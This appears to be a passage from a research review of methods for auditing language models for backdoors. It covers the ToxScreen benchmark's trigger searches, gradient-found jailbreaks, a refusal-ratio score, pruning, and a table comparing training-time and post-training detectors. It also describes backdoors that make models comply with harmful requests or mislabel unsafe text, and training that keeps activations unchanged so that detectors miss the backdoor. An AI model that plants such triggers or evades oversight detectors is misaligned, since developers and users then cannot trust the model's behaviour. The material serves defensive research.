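Trigger recovery looks less effective in a larger test. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They poisoned 1 to 10 per cent of the fine-tuning examples, usually 10 per cent. The backdoors made models comply with harmful requests, mislabel unsafe text as safe, write negative answers or disparage a particular person. In this test, the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model.

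The most successful search added one candidate string at a time to about 150 prompts and measured how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and among the top three in 17. But the researchers had put the trigger in the candidate pool, alongside about 24,000 random tokens. A random sample of that size from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 would include a given token less than a fifth of the time.

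Even this limited search takes about 3.6 million answers. An auditor could test every token in the vocabulary as a trigger with about five times as many answers, but there are more than 16 billion possible two-token triggers.

A high success rate also does not prove that the auditor has found a planted trigger. In one Llama-3.1-8B model, a typical random token made the model comply with 53 per cent of harmful requests. In a Qwen model meant to label unsafe text, 97 per cent of the random candidates flipped the label. Such models are unsafe to release, but the search does not show why.

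Hughes and colleagues also tried using the model's gradients to build a trigger token by token. This search never recovered the planted trigger and instead found general-purpose jailbreaks. To distinguish the two, they measured how strongly changes to the input affect the way the weights produce a refusal. If this connection has strength $\sigma$, the score for a candidate $c$ is

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma(\text{prompt without } c)}$$

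A backdoor trigger tends to bypass the refusal mechanism, which lowers the ratio more than most jailbreaks do. In a post about the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that combining this ratio with a direct measure of refusal recovered 42 per cent of triggers, while the gradient searches recovered none.

They also argue that nobody can search for a backdoor without knowing the unwanted behaviour, because a harmless instruction such as "Respond Spanish:" works much like a planted trigger. This is a serious objection to any claim that one scanner could find every backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues' work supports it, since they needed separate tests for fixed answers and insecure code.

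The backdoors often had side effects that an auditor might notice. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, changed by up to ten percentage points. But the researchers measured this against a matching clean model, which they assume the defender does not have.

Hughes and colleagues also trained some models to keep their internal activations close to the original model's on prompts without the trigger, which could defeat detectors that look for a shift in activations. The training worked for many of the negative-answer backdoors, but reduced the average success rate of the harmful-compliance backdoors from about 39 to 9 per cent.

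Removing parts of a model did not reliably repair it. Cutting half of the attention heads, which pass information between tokens, reduced the success rate of the harmful-compliance backdoor from about 21 to 10 per cent, but the models kept only about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. With 90 per cent of their parts removed, some models gave negative answers more often than before, and their knowledge scores fell to chance.

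Other researchers are trying to recover triggers that depend on meaning. Qin, Hua and colleagues recovered such triggers for simple test backdoors by analysing the models' internal features, but their methods failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to describe its own trigger.

### Comparing the main methods

The table lists the smallest attack that researchers tested each method on. The methods did not always detect these attacks. "Either" means the attacker could be an outsider who poisons the data or a dishonest trainer.

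| Method | Adversary | Earliest alarm | Smallest attack tested | Largest model and training stage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Dishonest trainer | End of a segment | About 3% extra data in a segment | 1 billion parameters, pretraining | 1.3% of training compute, plus replays |
| Seddik and colleagues | Dishonest trainer | At the bad step | 10% of one batch | About 1.7 billion, fine-tuning | At least a third of training compute |
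| Liu and Sharma | Dishonest trainer | Soon after a sampled bad step | Altered examples spread over the run | 2.02 billion, for cost | Up to 19% more training time |
| *ReplayAudit* | Dishonest trainer | After the run | One skipped update | 7 billion, LoRA fine-tuning | 13–50% more training time, plus the audit |
| Wu and colleagues | Either, if the poison is in the declared data | Before training | 10% of examples | 7 billion, fine-tuning | 40 minutes for a run of about four hours |
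| TRACE | Either | At a checkpoint | 1% of examples | 14 billion, fine-tuning | 12–24 short reference runs |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Either | After training | Half of the examples | 14 billion, fine-tuning | 510 generated texts, plus scoring |
| Hughes and colleagues | Either | After training | 1% of examples, usually 10% | 70 billion, fine-tuning | About 3.6 million answers per token search |

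The two searches of finished models need only the weights, so an auditor could also run them on checkpoints during fine-tuning. Neither team tested how early they would work.

### Use in real training runs

OPEN-1B, the openly published model from Donaghy and colleagues, is the clearest example of a real training run that outsiders can check. DeepSeek's deterministic training software would also make exact replay easier, but it is not an audit system.

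Microsoft already scans prominent models in its Foundry service for malware (malicious code in the model's files). It presents its backdoor detector, which examines finished models, as research towards a practical scanner. Choi and colleagues, Seddik and colleagues, and Liu and Sharma tested their methods in experiments, not on a commercial developer's live training run. Their results do not show that any developer, cloud provider or public body uses such checks in production, though a company could be doing so privately.
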